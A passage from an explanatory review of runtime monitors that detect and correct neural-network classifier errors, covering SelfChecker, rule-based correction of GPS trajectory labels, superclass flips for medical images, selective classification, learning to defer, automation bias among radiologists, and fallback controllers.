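| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 1,210 | 164 | +18 | 15% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 386 | 107 | +24 | 34% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 413 | 59 | +3 | 15% | 14% |
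| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2,797 | 439 | −63 | 13% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 2,468 | 493 | −67 | 17% | 20% |

SelfChecker found the right label for only about 13% to 34% of the errors it flagged on datasets other than MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. A random choice among the nine other classes would be right 11% of the time, so the 15% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks is barely better than guessing. Accuracy still rose slightly on the ten-class datasets because SelfChecker raised few false alarms. But several of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance, including the one for ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, where SelfChecker corrected about 97 errors and introduced 91 new ones.

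On CIFAR-100, SelfChecker's labels were right far more often than a random choice among 99 classes, which would succeed 1% of the time, but still fell short of the share needed. Xiao and colleagues say this is because finding the right class among 100 is harder and because the validation set had only 100 images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 gets about 30% of CIFAR-100 images wrong, so SelfChecker has only roughly 30 errors per label from which to infer which of the 99 other classes that label tends to be confused with. The network's 20 layers also allow more than a million layer combinations, so some will fit those few errors by luck. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the replacement labels helped when there were more than 200 validation images per class.

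Withholding the flagged answers would have lowered the error rate more than replacing their labels did. For ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, replacing the labels lowered the error rate only from 7.3% to 7.2%. Withholding the 467 flagged answers would have left 350 errors among 9,533 answers, an error rate of 3.7%.

Xiao and colleagues argue that even a small gain in accuracy matters in a self-driving car, which makes tens of decisions a second. But a monitor can achieve a small net gain while introducing many new errors, some of which may be more dangerous than the ones it corrects.

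### A second run on a regenerated image

In the follow-up paper *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues call the improvement from SelfChecker's labels "not significant". Their new version, SelfChecker++, raises flags the same way but uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that resemble the training data, to get the replacement label. For each flagged prediction, it searches for the generated image closest to the original and uses the classifier's label for that image.

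The tests used images from three datasets, mixing ordinary images with ones altered by four kinds of attack. The table gives the average accuracy over all 12 combinations of dataset and attack.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Network alone | 48.68% |
| With SelfChecker's labels | 51.20% |
| With SelfChecker++ | 69.57% |
| Regenerating every image, flagged or not | 55.27% |

Regenerating an image can remove an attacker's changes, but it also removes details that the classifier needs. On CIFAR-10, regenerating every image cut the network's accuracy from 45–54% to 25–29%. Regenerating only the flagged images avoided most of this loss.

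The results combine attacked and ordinary images, so they don't show how often SelfChecker++ corrects mistakes on ordinary images. The search is also slow. For ResNet-20, SelfChecker++ took about 259 milliseconds to check an image and find a new label, compared with 43 for SelfChecker.

### Error detection and correction rules

*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) uses written rules instead of activations. Its base classifiers classify a sequence of GPS positions as walking, cycling, driving, or riding a bus or train.

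The rules are built from conditions, which are yes-or-no facts about an input. One condition is whether the traveller moved faster than a limit based on the training data. The others come from additional classifiers, each of which judges whether a track belongs to one particular class. People choose the conditions, and an algorithm learns from labelled data how to combine them into two kinds of rule:

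- Detection: if the network predicts class i and any of the chosen conditions holds, the label is wrong.
- Correction: if the network predicts class r and condition q holds, the right label is j.

The system applies the detection rules first and changes each rejected label to "unknown". Correction rules can then assign a new label to those tracks only. For example, a detection rule might reject "bus" when the train classifier gives a positive result, and a correction rule might then change the label to "train". A correction rule can contain several such pairs of condition and predicted class.

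A detection rule's support, s, is the share of the network's predictions of a class that the rule rejects. Its confidence, c, is its flag precision, the share of those rejected predictions that are wrong.

The effect on a class depends on these numbers and on the network's precision and recall for that class. Precision, P, is the share of "walk" labels that are right, and recall, R, is the share of real walks that the network labels "walk". Rejecting labels can never increase recall. Xi and colleagues prove that it falls by exactly

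(1 − c) × s × R / P

Suppose there are 1,250 real walks, and the network labels 1,000 tracks "walk", 800 of them correctly. Then P is 0.8 and R is 0.64. A rule rejects 100 of these labels, 90 of them wrong, so s is 0.1 and c is 0.9. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.008. A direct count gives the same result, since the rule removes 10 correct labels and 10 / 1,250 is 0.008.

Before the algorithm learns a detection rule, the developer sets the largest acceptable loss of recall. In the example, a limit of 2% means that the rule may reject at most 25 correct "walk" labels. The algorithm discards any condition that would exceed this limit by itself. From the remaining conditions, it repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total number of errors caught without exceeding the limit. This greedy method may miss the best combination, but Xi and colleagues show that it can fall short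 only by a bounded amount.

The correction rules use only the conditions that the detection rules selected. For each new label, the algorithm ranks the pairs of condition and predicted class by how often that label would be right. It discards any pair whose rate is no higher than the network's existing precision for the new label.

### Accurate detection, little correction

Xi and colleagues tested the rules on GPS tracks from the GeoLife project, using three networks: a convolutional network (CNN), a CNN with recurrent layers that process the track in order (LRCN), and an LRCN with an attention mechanism. They kept all segments of a journey in either the training data or the test data. Earlier studies had often put segments of the same journey in both, which makes a classifier look better than it is.

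| Network | Errors caught | Flag precision | F1 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 98.2% | 98.7% | 0.984 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| LRCN | 78.0% | 99.6% | 0.875 | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCN with attention | 94.1% | 99.9% | 0.969 | 75.1% | 76.3% |

Error detection was close to perfect as measured by F1, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Xi and colleagues report the largest accuracy gain as 1.7%, a relative figure equal to 1.3 percentage points. The CNN had the best error detection, but its accuracy did not improve.

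If the detection and accuracy results come from the same rules and tracks, the rules repaired very few of the errors they found. The LRCN misclassifies about 253 of every 1,000 tracks. The rules flag 197 of these errors and raise about one false alarm. The net gain is 13 right answers, so the rules repaired about 14 errors, or 7% of those they flagged. The repair rate is about 5% for the version with attention and at most about 1% for the CNN.

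Even a crude method should do better than this. When a flagged label is wrong, the right one is among the other four classes, so a monitor that always chose the class most often correct in such cases for that label would repair at least a quarter of the flagged errors. For the CNN, that would be about 60 repairs per 1,000 tracks, against only about three false alarms.

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025), by members of the same research group, discusses why detection has seemed easier than correction. The network may often be wrong about the tracks that meet a condition even though its label is still the most probable one for them, as with the 67% "cat".

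That can't explain the results for the GPS tracks, because nearly 99% or more of the flagged labels were wrong. A more likely explanation is the test that a correction rule has to pass. Suppose that 100 tracks labelled "bus" meet a condition, and 60 of them are train journeys, 30 are car journeys and 10 are bus journeys. Changing all of them to "train" would correct 60 labels but make 10 correct ones wrong. But if 75% of the network's existing "train" labels are right, the algorithm discards the rule, because only 60% of the changed labels would be right.

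Shakarian and colleagues prove that adding labels with a lower chance of being right reduces the precision of the class that receives them. In the example, "train" labels become less reliable on average, even though the system gives 50 more right answers overall. The algorithm therefore puts the precision of each class ahead of total accuracy. A developer who cares most about the number of right answers should compare the new label with the old one, as the break-even condition does.

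Their paper also gives an exact formula for how much a detection rule changes precision:

change in precision = s / (1 − s) × (c − (1 − P))

For the walking rule, precision rises by 0.1 / 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.078, from 80% to 87.8%. Under this formula, rejecting labels raises precision only if errors are more common among the rejected labels than among all labels of that class. The proof doesn't assume that the conditions are independent of each other or of the network's errors.

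### Tracks from classes the network never learned

The rules raised accuracy more when the test data contained unfamiliar classes. Xi and colleagues trained the networks without any walking or driving tracks, then tested them on data that included both. The rules were learned from the same limited data, so they couldn't assign either missing label. Accuracy still rose by 6.41% to 8.51%, which Xi and colleagues attribute to error detection. Rejecting a label can raise accuracy only if the scoring counts "unknown" as a right answer for these tracks, so this result reflects how well the rules recognise unfamiliar inputs rather than how well they find the right label.

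Xi and colleagues added some examples of walking and driving to the data used for learning the correction rules, which could then assign those missing labels. With 20% of the available examples, accuracy reached 65% for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%, without any change to the networks themselves. In the emotion experiment, a corrector similarly restored a class that the network had never learned.

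### Later work with rules

Researchers have since tried other sources of conditions. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (2024) covers classifiers that give both a specific and a general label, and uses one to check the other. In an example from Shakarian and colleagues, a classifier labels a car both "Toyota" and "US". Because these labels conflict, one rule can reject "Toyota" and another can replace it with "Dodge" if that is usually the right answer in such cases. The conflict alone doesn't determine the correction, since the car could be a Ford, or "US" could be the wrong label.

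*Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (Lee, Ngu and colleagues, 2024) uses rules to combine several networks that predict sudden rises in metal prices. The combination improved precision by up to 6.42%, recall by up to 29.41% and F1 by up to 13.24% over the best single networks. Choosing a replacement is easier here than for GPS tracks because there are only two labels, spike and no spike. The other networks can also catch spikes that one network misses.

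*Adopting Misclassification Detection and Outlier Modification to Fault Correction* (Chu, 2022) describes a method that changes a label only if the input is an outlier and the label belongs to a pair of classes that the network often confuses. Across four public datasets, the largest improvement in accuracy was 2.12%.

When a language model writes mathematical equations, a monitor has no fixed list of labels to choose from. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) uses rules to find errors, then describes the broken rules in a new prompt so that the language model can write the correction.

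### Choosing among several models' labels

More recent work by the same group uses rules only to detect errors and takes the replacement label from another model. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) combines several networks that locate and classify objects in simulated aerial images. The images show a city in mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves.

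Each network has its own detection rules, which remove labels that are probably wrong. The system then selects which classes to accept from each network. For example, it might accept "vehicle" labels from the network trained in fog but reject that network's "pedestrian" labels. The goal is to label as many objects as possible while keeping the number of contradictions, such as one object labelled both "vehicle" and "pedestrian", below a limit. An exact solver can find the best selection, and a faster search evaluates one network and class at a time. If an object still has two labels, an optional tie-breaker keeps the one with higher confidence.

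Across 15 test sets, this improved F1 by an average of 13.6% and accuracy by 16.6% over the best individual network. These gains are much larger than those the correction rules achieved on GPS tracks, but the system needs several trained networks. Because the baseline is a single network, part of the gain is the ordinary benefit of using more than one.

A 2026 sequel, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), provides a more demanding comparison. It uses six networks, each trained in different weather, and replaces the hand-written conditions with ones learned from activations. For each network and class, the method summarises the training activations as three typical points. A small model then uses a new detection's distances to these points to estimate the probability that the detection is wrong.

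On unaltered data, the system was no more accurate than simpler majority voting among the networks, with an F1 within 0.005 of the best form of voting. It did better than voting when an attacker made a minority of the networks agree on wrong labels. With 90% of those labels flipped, its average F1 was 0.42, compared with 0.35 for plurality voting.

Before comparing the methods, Leiva and colleagues also used the true labels to remove every detection that didn't correspond to a real object. The scores therefore measure only how well the methods choose labels for real objects, and a deployed system couldn't filter its detections this way.

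### The superclass flip

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, reduce the number of candidate labels by sorting the classes into two groups. Their skin-lesion classifier distinguishes seven types, four benign and three malignant. The method tries to correct only grave errors, which confuse a benign lesion with a malignant one. Confusing two benign types counts as a minor error.

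Two small models decide whether to change a label. Both are gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. They read only the base classifier's class probabilities:

1. An error detector judges whether the label is wrong. If it finds no error, the system keeps the label.
2. If the detector flags the label, an error-type classifier judges whether the true class is in the same group or the other one. If it is in the same group, the system keeps the label.
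3. If the true class appears to be in the other group, the system switches to the most probable class there.

Suppose the base classifier gives a lesion these probabilities:

| Type | Group | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | Malignant | 0.40 |
| Melanocytic nevus (a mole) | Benign | 0.35 |
| Benign keratosis | Benign | 0.20 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Malignant | 0.05 |

If the two models judge the label "melanoma" to be a grave error, the system changes it to "melanocytic nevus", the most probable benign type.

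This example also shows how a monitor can find a better answer without new information about the image. The benign types have a total probability of 0.55, so if these probabilities are accurate, "benign" is the best guess about the group even though melanoma is the most probable single type. The trees can also learn more complicated patterns, such as probabilities that usually accompany a particular mistake.

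Keeping the original label after a flag limits the damage from false alarms. It also means the system doesn't try to correct minor errors, which would require choosing another type within the same group.

### Results on skin, prostate and animal images

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the flip on images of skin lesions, prostate tissue and pets. The prostate classifier has one class for healthy tissue and three for cancer of increasing severity. The pet classifier distinguishes 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds, and confusing a cat with a dog counts as a grave error. The table gives the number of images before and after correction. The "after" figure for cats called dogs is calculated from the total.

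| | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue | Pets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 1,512 | 2,122 | 18,500 |
| Right class | 1,198 → 1,262 | 1,452 → 1,468 | 14,220 → 14,363 |
| All grave errors | 220 → 145 | 191 → 167 | 1,843 → 1,702 |
| Benign called malignant | 153 → 75 | 55 → 52 | – |
| Malignant called benign | 67 → 70 | 136 → 115 | – |
| Cats called dogs | – | – | 848 → 705 |
| Dogs called cats | – | – | 995 → 997 |
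| Minor errors | 94 → 105 | 479 → 487 | 2,437 → 2,435 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets, by 4.2 percentage points on skin lesions and about 0.8 points each on prostate tissue and pets. The gain on skin lesions was much larger than with SelfChecker or the GPS rules.

Grave errors on skin lesions fell by 34%, but missed malignancies rose from 67 to 70. All of the improvement came from labelling fewer benign lesions as malignant, which spares some patients worry and perhaps a biopsy. The increase of three missed malignancies could be chance, but the result gives no evidence that the flip reduces missed cancers.

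The flip removed 78 false positives but added three missed malignancies, so it reduces total harm if a missed malignancy is less than 26 times as bad as a false positive. A hospital might well consider it worse than that. The flip looks better on prostate tissue, where it reduced missed cancers from 136 to 115 and also slightly reduced false positives.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates see the increase in minor errors on the medical images as a benefit, because the system has turned some dangerous errors into milder ones. In one of their examples, the classifier calls a malignant lesion benign, and the system changes the label to the wrong malignant type. The prostate results fit this description. On skin lesions, however, confusions between malignant types fell from 30 to 27, while confusions between benign types rose from 64 to 78. The milder errors there were benign lesions previously called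 malignant.

The error detector was weak on every dataset. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.42 on skin lesions, 0.32 on pets and 0.09, close to chance, on prostate tissue. About half of its flags on prostate tissue were false alarms, so changing every flagged label would have lowered accuracy. The system changed a flagged label only if the error-type classifier also classified it as a grave error. On prostate tissue, that classifier was much better than the detector, with a coefficient of 0.84.

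That coefficient measures how well the error-type classifier separates grave errors from minor ones. A false alarm is a correct prediction, so it is neither, and Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained the classifier only on wrong predictions. They also report only totals, so we don't know how many correct labels the flip made wrong. A net gain of 16 correct labels on prostate tissue could come from correcting 16 labels and making none wrong, or from correcting 60 and making 44 wrong. In the second case, the gain could easily be due to chance.

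Detection may be weak partly because both models learned from the base classifier's probabilities on its own training images, rather than on held-out data, which SafetyCage used.

On skin lesions, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also compared the flip with a separate network trained only to distinguish benign from malignant. That network chose the right group for 89.4% of lesions, and the system with the flip did so for 90.4%, a difference of about 15 images. The flip adds only 0.1 milliseconds per image, much less than running another network, and the system still names a specific lesion type.

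### What extra information each system uses

The systems differ in how much they know that the base classifier's own output doesn't contain.

| System | Source of the replacement label | Information from outside the base classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SelfChecker | Earlier layers | Record of past confusions |
| SelfChecker++ | Second run of the same network | A model of what training images look like |
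| Correction rules | Past mistakes under the same conditions | Speed limit and other classifiers |
| Choosing among models | Labels from other networks | Everything those networks learned |
| Superclass flip | The classifier's own probabilities | Groups of classes and a record of past errors |

More information didn't always lead to more corrections. The GPS rules could draw on other classifiers and detected nearly all the errors, but corrected few of them. The superclass flip used little more than the probabilities, yet achieved a larger gain on skin lesions. Its task was easier because there were only two groups, benign and malignant, so correctly detecting that the predicted group was wrong also identified the right one.

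The skin-lesion classifier may also have had an unusually simple fault. It often labelled benign lesions as malignant, and nearly all of the flip's benefit came from reversing those labels. A developer might achieve much the same by requiring a higher probability for a malignant label. Another simple alternative would be to add up the probabilities in each group. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates don't report comparing the flip with either method, so it isn't clear how much the two extra models contribute.

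The simplest replacement for a flagged label is the network's own second choice, which takes no extra training or computation. Neither the SelfChecker study nor the GPS rules study compares its replacement labels with that second choice or reports how often it was right.

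## What happens when a monitor withholds an answer, alerts a person or starts a fallback?

A monitor can withhold a flagged answer, pass the case to a reviewer or start a fallback without identifying the correct label. Whether that helps depends on what the user, the reviewer or the rest of the system does next.

### Reading a risk–coverage curve

Selective classification withholds an answer when a confidence score is too low. Its performance is measured by coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Chow's rule sets a single threshold based on the penalty assigned to a withheld answer, while a risk–coverage curve shows risk and coverage at every threshold.

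The table gives five points on the curve for the classifier in the earlier worked example, which got 800 of 10,000 inputs wrong. The monitor withholds the most suspicious predictions first. The error counts in the last two rows are new assumptions.

| Answers withheld | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 8.0% |
| 200 | 180 | 98% | 6.3% |
| 664 | 480 | 93% | 3.4% |
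| 2,000 | 700 | 80% | 1.3% |
| 4,000 | 770 | 60% | 0.5% |

A developer who can tolerate a risk of 2% has to accept a coverage between 80% and 93%. As the monitor withholds more answers, it loses more correct ones for each error it catches. Only 20 of the first 200 withheld answers are correct, but going from 664 withheld answers to 2,000 loses about five correct answers for each additional error caught, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 loses about 28. A monitor that withheld answers at random would leave the risk at 8% whatever the coverage, and a perfect one would bring it to zero at 92% coverage.

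The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues provides some real data points. Each row shows a different set of monitors at a fixed threshold, so the points don't form a single curve. The percentages are calculated from the published results for ordinary test images.

| Monitors in use | Coverage | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 20.2% |
| Values near the network's output | 89% | 18.1% |
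| Image properties | 81% | 19.9% |
| Aircraft position and attitude | 80% | 19.6% |
| Position and values near the output | 72% | 17.6% |
| All three | 59% | 17.7% |

Adding the image check to the other two monitors withheld another 13% of images without making the remaining answers more reliable. When the image check was used alone, the network was wrong on about 21% of the images it flagged, compared with 20% of all images, so the check was hardly better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues still call the monitors complementary, because the number of errors they catch together is close to the sum of what each catches alone.

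### Blocking a label altogether

A developer can also remove a label from the system's vocabulary, so that no input receives it. Google did this with "gorilla". In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had given that label to pictures of him and a friend, both of whom are Black. Google apologised and promised immediate action, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

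The label was still missing more than two years later. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test on 40,000 images in which searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" returned results, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing. Google confirmed that it had blocked those four terms. Some of the apes that those searches missed still appeared in searches for "forest" or "zoo".

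*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (The New York Times, 2023) describes the latest known test. Google Photos again found no gorillas, and now no baboons or orangutans either, which suggests that Google had widened the block. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes didn't outweigh the risk of harm. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, speculated that the software could by then tell apes from people, but that Google and Apple didn't want to risk their reputations on it.

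Blocking the label "gorilla" has the same effect as a monitor that flags every use of it, right or wrong. The block guarantees that the app will never again label a person a gorilla, which no detector covered so far could do, but it also removes every correct "gorilla" label. If the app would label 100,000 gorillas correctly for each person it mislabelled, the block is worthwhile when one such insult is more than 100,000 times as bad as a missing label. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended the block to The New York Times on these grounds, since people rarely need to find a gorilla in their photographs. The same block would be unsuitable for a wildlife-counting app, which needs to label gorillas.

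A narrower policy would withhold "gorilla" only when a second program finds a person in the picture. But two former Google employees blamed the original error on a shortage of Black people in the training photographs, and a person detector trained on photographs with the same shortage could fail on the same pictures.

A block on search terms is also easy to get around. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) relayed a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, but "hemp" brought up the same photographs.

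### Learning when to defer

If withheld cases go to a person, the system should consider both the classifier's confidence and whether the person is likely to do better than the classifier. Learning-to-defer methods train a rule to make this comparison, using records of the classifier's answer, the person's answer and the true label for each input. Some versions train the classifier at the same time, but the rule can also be trained alone while the classifier stays fixed.

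Let m be the probability that the classifier is right about an input, h the probability that the person would be right, and q the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Keeping the classifier's answer has an expected cost of 1 − m, and asking the person costs 1 − h + q. The system should therefore defer when

h − q > m

This is Chow's rule with a cost of withholding that varies from input to input. Suppose q is 0.05:

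| Photograph | Classifier right (m) | Person right (h) | h − q | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | Keep |
| Dog in an odd pose | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Defer |
| Badly blurred animal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Keep |

A monitor that simply deferred everything below 0.8 would also send the blurred photograph to a person who can't identify the animal either.

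Estimating h is difficult because most datasets contain true labels but no record of what a particular reviewer would have said, and reviewers differ. They may also answer differently after seeing an alarm or the classifier's answer.

### How people respond to false alarms

The best controlled evidence on this last point comes from radiology. It is indirect, because the AI in these studies checks scans for disease, whereas a runtime monitor checks another program's answers. In both cases, a person must decide how much to trust a warning that may be wrong.

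In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating. The table compares readers by experience.

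| Experience | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI mark | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 63% → 23% | 80% → 20% |
| Moderate | 60% → 47% | 81% → 25% |
| Extensive | 63% → 63% | 82% → 46% |

Experience helped in both experiments but gave full protection only on the brain scans, where each percentage is based on just 30 ratings. The mammogram experiment probably overstates the problem in ordinary practice, because Dratsch and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

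False alarms can also use up the time a monitor was supposed to save. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed radiologists who worked with an alarm for bleeding in the brain. Neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to say the time spent reviewing false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, but the difference could be due to chance. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone had started to ignore real alarms.

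In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram independently, and a further review settles disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) cites a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that measured the extra work when AI replaced one of the radiologists. Independent human readings halved and the programme found as many cancers, but 38% more cases needed the further review.

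The 2026 study used AI as the first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI wrongly flagged cancer more often at the chosen threshold and the second readers' scepticism didn't make up for the extra false alarms.

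Fear of blame gives people another reason to follow an alarm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI had found. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, this information reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient from half to a third.

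### How people respond when no alarm sounds

People are also affected when a monitor gives no warning. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 with a cancer that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of cancers without AI but only 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. If those figures refer to the 14 missed cancers, the median reader found ten without AI and five or six with it. Gaze measurements showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which may explain the drop.

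If people find fewer of the errors that a monitor doesn't flag, this could cancel out the benefit of a monitor that misses many errors. Suppose a person checks every answer a classifier gives. Without a monitor, the person finds 71% of the errors and misses 29%. With one, the person corrects every flagged error but finds only 39% of the others. If the monitor catches a share s of all errors, the share that both miss is 0.61 × (1 − s), which is below 0.29 only if s is more than about 52%. SelfChecker caught 61% of errors on average and ConfidNet 54%, so by this estimate they would help a careful checker only a little. The 71% and 39% figures come from one small experiment, and someone who wouldn't otherwise check the answers has much more to gain.

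People can follow an AI's mistakes and still do better with its help. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers' AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.900 with AI, and they spent 17 seconds less on each image. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers followed it in 70% of its misses and 70% to 76% of its false alarms (the published percentages are slightly inconsistent). The gain was large because the AI was usually right and readers often made mistakes without it.

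In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists did no better on average when they saw AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, which seems to contradict the other experiments, but they also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence. If a radiologist and an AI both overlook the same faint shadow, their agreement is weak evidence that the patient is healthy, yet it may make the radiologist much more confident. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues favour giving most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This supports learning to defer over showing an alarm beside every doubtful answer.

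The way a system presents its warnings makes some difference. Bernstein and Atalay gave six radiologists chest X-rays with AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong results led the radiologists to miss more findings and report more false positives, but they made fewer errors of both kinds when the AI outlined the suspicious region, which gave them a specific claim to check. False positives also fell when the radiologists knew that the AI's results wouldn't stay in the patient's record, which fits the experiment with mock jurors.

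### Passing the case to a larger model

A monitor can refer flagged inputs to a larger model instead of a person, which saves money because the larger model runs only on those inputs. In the worked example, the monitor flags 664 of 10,000 inputs, or 6.6%. If the larger model costs 20 times as much to run as the base classifier, the average cost per input is 1 + 0.066 × 20, or about 2.3 times the base classifier's cost, compared with 20 times for using the larger model on every input.

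The errors a monitor misses limit how much accuracy a larger fallback model can add. If the larger model is right on 60% of the flagged inputs, it gets 266 of them wrong. Adding the 320 errors the monitor missed gives 586 wrong answers, or 5.9%, down from 8%. Even a perfect larger model would leave those 320 errors. Using a larger model with a 4% error rate on every input would be more accurate, but it would cost more than eight times as much.

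The second model could also be simpler than the first. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, suggest this for software that looks for lung nodules in chest X-rays. If the main model isn't confident about a suspicious nodule, a rule-based model gives a second opinion, and the case is escalated only if the two keep disagreeing. Written rules are less likely to share a neural network's mistakes, but Yang and Wang haven't tested the idea.

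### Asking a person for the label

In active monitoring, the system requests the correct label from a person whenever the monitor flags an input, and learns from the reply. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) presents such a system for classifiers that receive inputs from new classes during use. It retrains a copy of the classifier, so the original stays unchanged.

This monitor builds on the boxes described earlier but gives a distance instead of a yes-or-no verdict. For each activation, it takes the difference from the centre of the group of training examples and divides it by half the box's width. The largest result is the distance. The earlier "cat" examples have their centre at (0.40, 0.48), and their box has half-widths of 0.11 and 0.03. For a new "cat" at (0.45, 0.30), the results are 0.05 / 0.11, or about 0.45, and 0.18 / 0.03, which is 6. The distance is therefore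 6, and a monitor with a threshold of 1 flags the label.

If the person says that the label was right after all, the flag was a false alarm. When fewer than 90% of the monitor's flags are correct, the system responds to a false alarm by raising the threshold for that class:

new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × (examples required / examples collected)

The required number of examples is the number the system needs to learn a new class. For example, if the threshold is 1, the false alarm had a distance of 1.6 and the system has collected twice the required number of examples, the new threshold is 1.3. Later false alarms move the threshold less because the system has more examples by then. If the person gives a different label, the system stores the example. Once it has enough examples of a new class, it retrains the copy to recognise that class.

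Lukina and colleagues tested this on networks trained on only about half the classes in each dataset. The system could request labels for 5% of the data, or 10% for the dataset of letters and digits. The table compares flag precision for their monitor, an ordinary box monitor and a monitor that flags any input whose maximum softmax score is below 0.9.

| Dataset | Distance | Boxes | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
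| Handwritten digits | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Clothes | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Letters and digits | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The distance monitor was best on four of the five datasets, but the test conditions were unusually favourable to all three monitors. About half the inputs initially came from classes the network didn't know, so a random flag had about a 50% chance of being correct. When new classes are rare, the same monitors would ask a person about many more inputs that the network had classified correctly. Lukina and colleagues leave that case to future work.

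The retrained copies learned some tasks much better than others. On traffic signs, they reached 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for a network trained on every class from the start. On CIFAR-10, they reached 54%, compared with 79%.

The experiments assumed that someone who knew the right label was always available. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), an extended version, relaxes this assumption by letting the person label flagged inputs in batches. It leaves open what the system should do with a flagged input until the label arrives. Active monitoring can improve later answers, but a robot that has to act now still needs a fallback.

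### Handing control to a simpler system

The fallback design described earlier is called runtime assurance. When a monitor detects a problem, a switch passes control from a complex controller, such as a neural network, to a simple, trusted one. Engineers then have to show that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work, and that control passes early enough, but they don't have to prove that the neural network is always right.

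When a monitor triggers a car's brakes for an obstacle, any delay in its response adds to the stopping distance. A car moving at speed v that slows at a rate a travels v² / 2a before it stops, plus vt if braking starts t seconds late. At 20 metres per second (45 mph) and a deceleration of 7 m/s², it needs 400 / 14, or about 29 metres. If the monitor takes one second to confirm the alarm before braking, the total rises to about 49 metres.

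*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a design for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway before take-off or after landing. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for about ten seconds. Waiting avoids false alarms from brief errors, which the steering can correct by itself. The fallbacks range from dead reckoning, which estimates position from earlier movement, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

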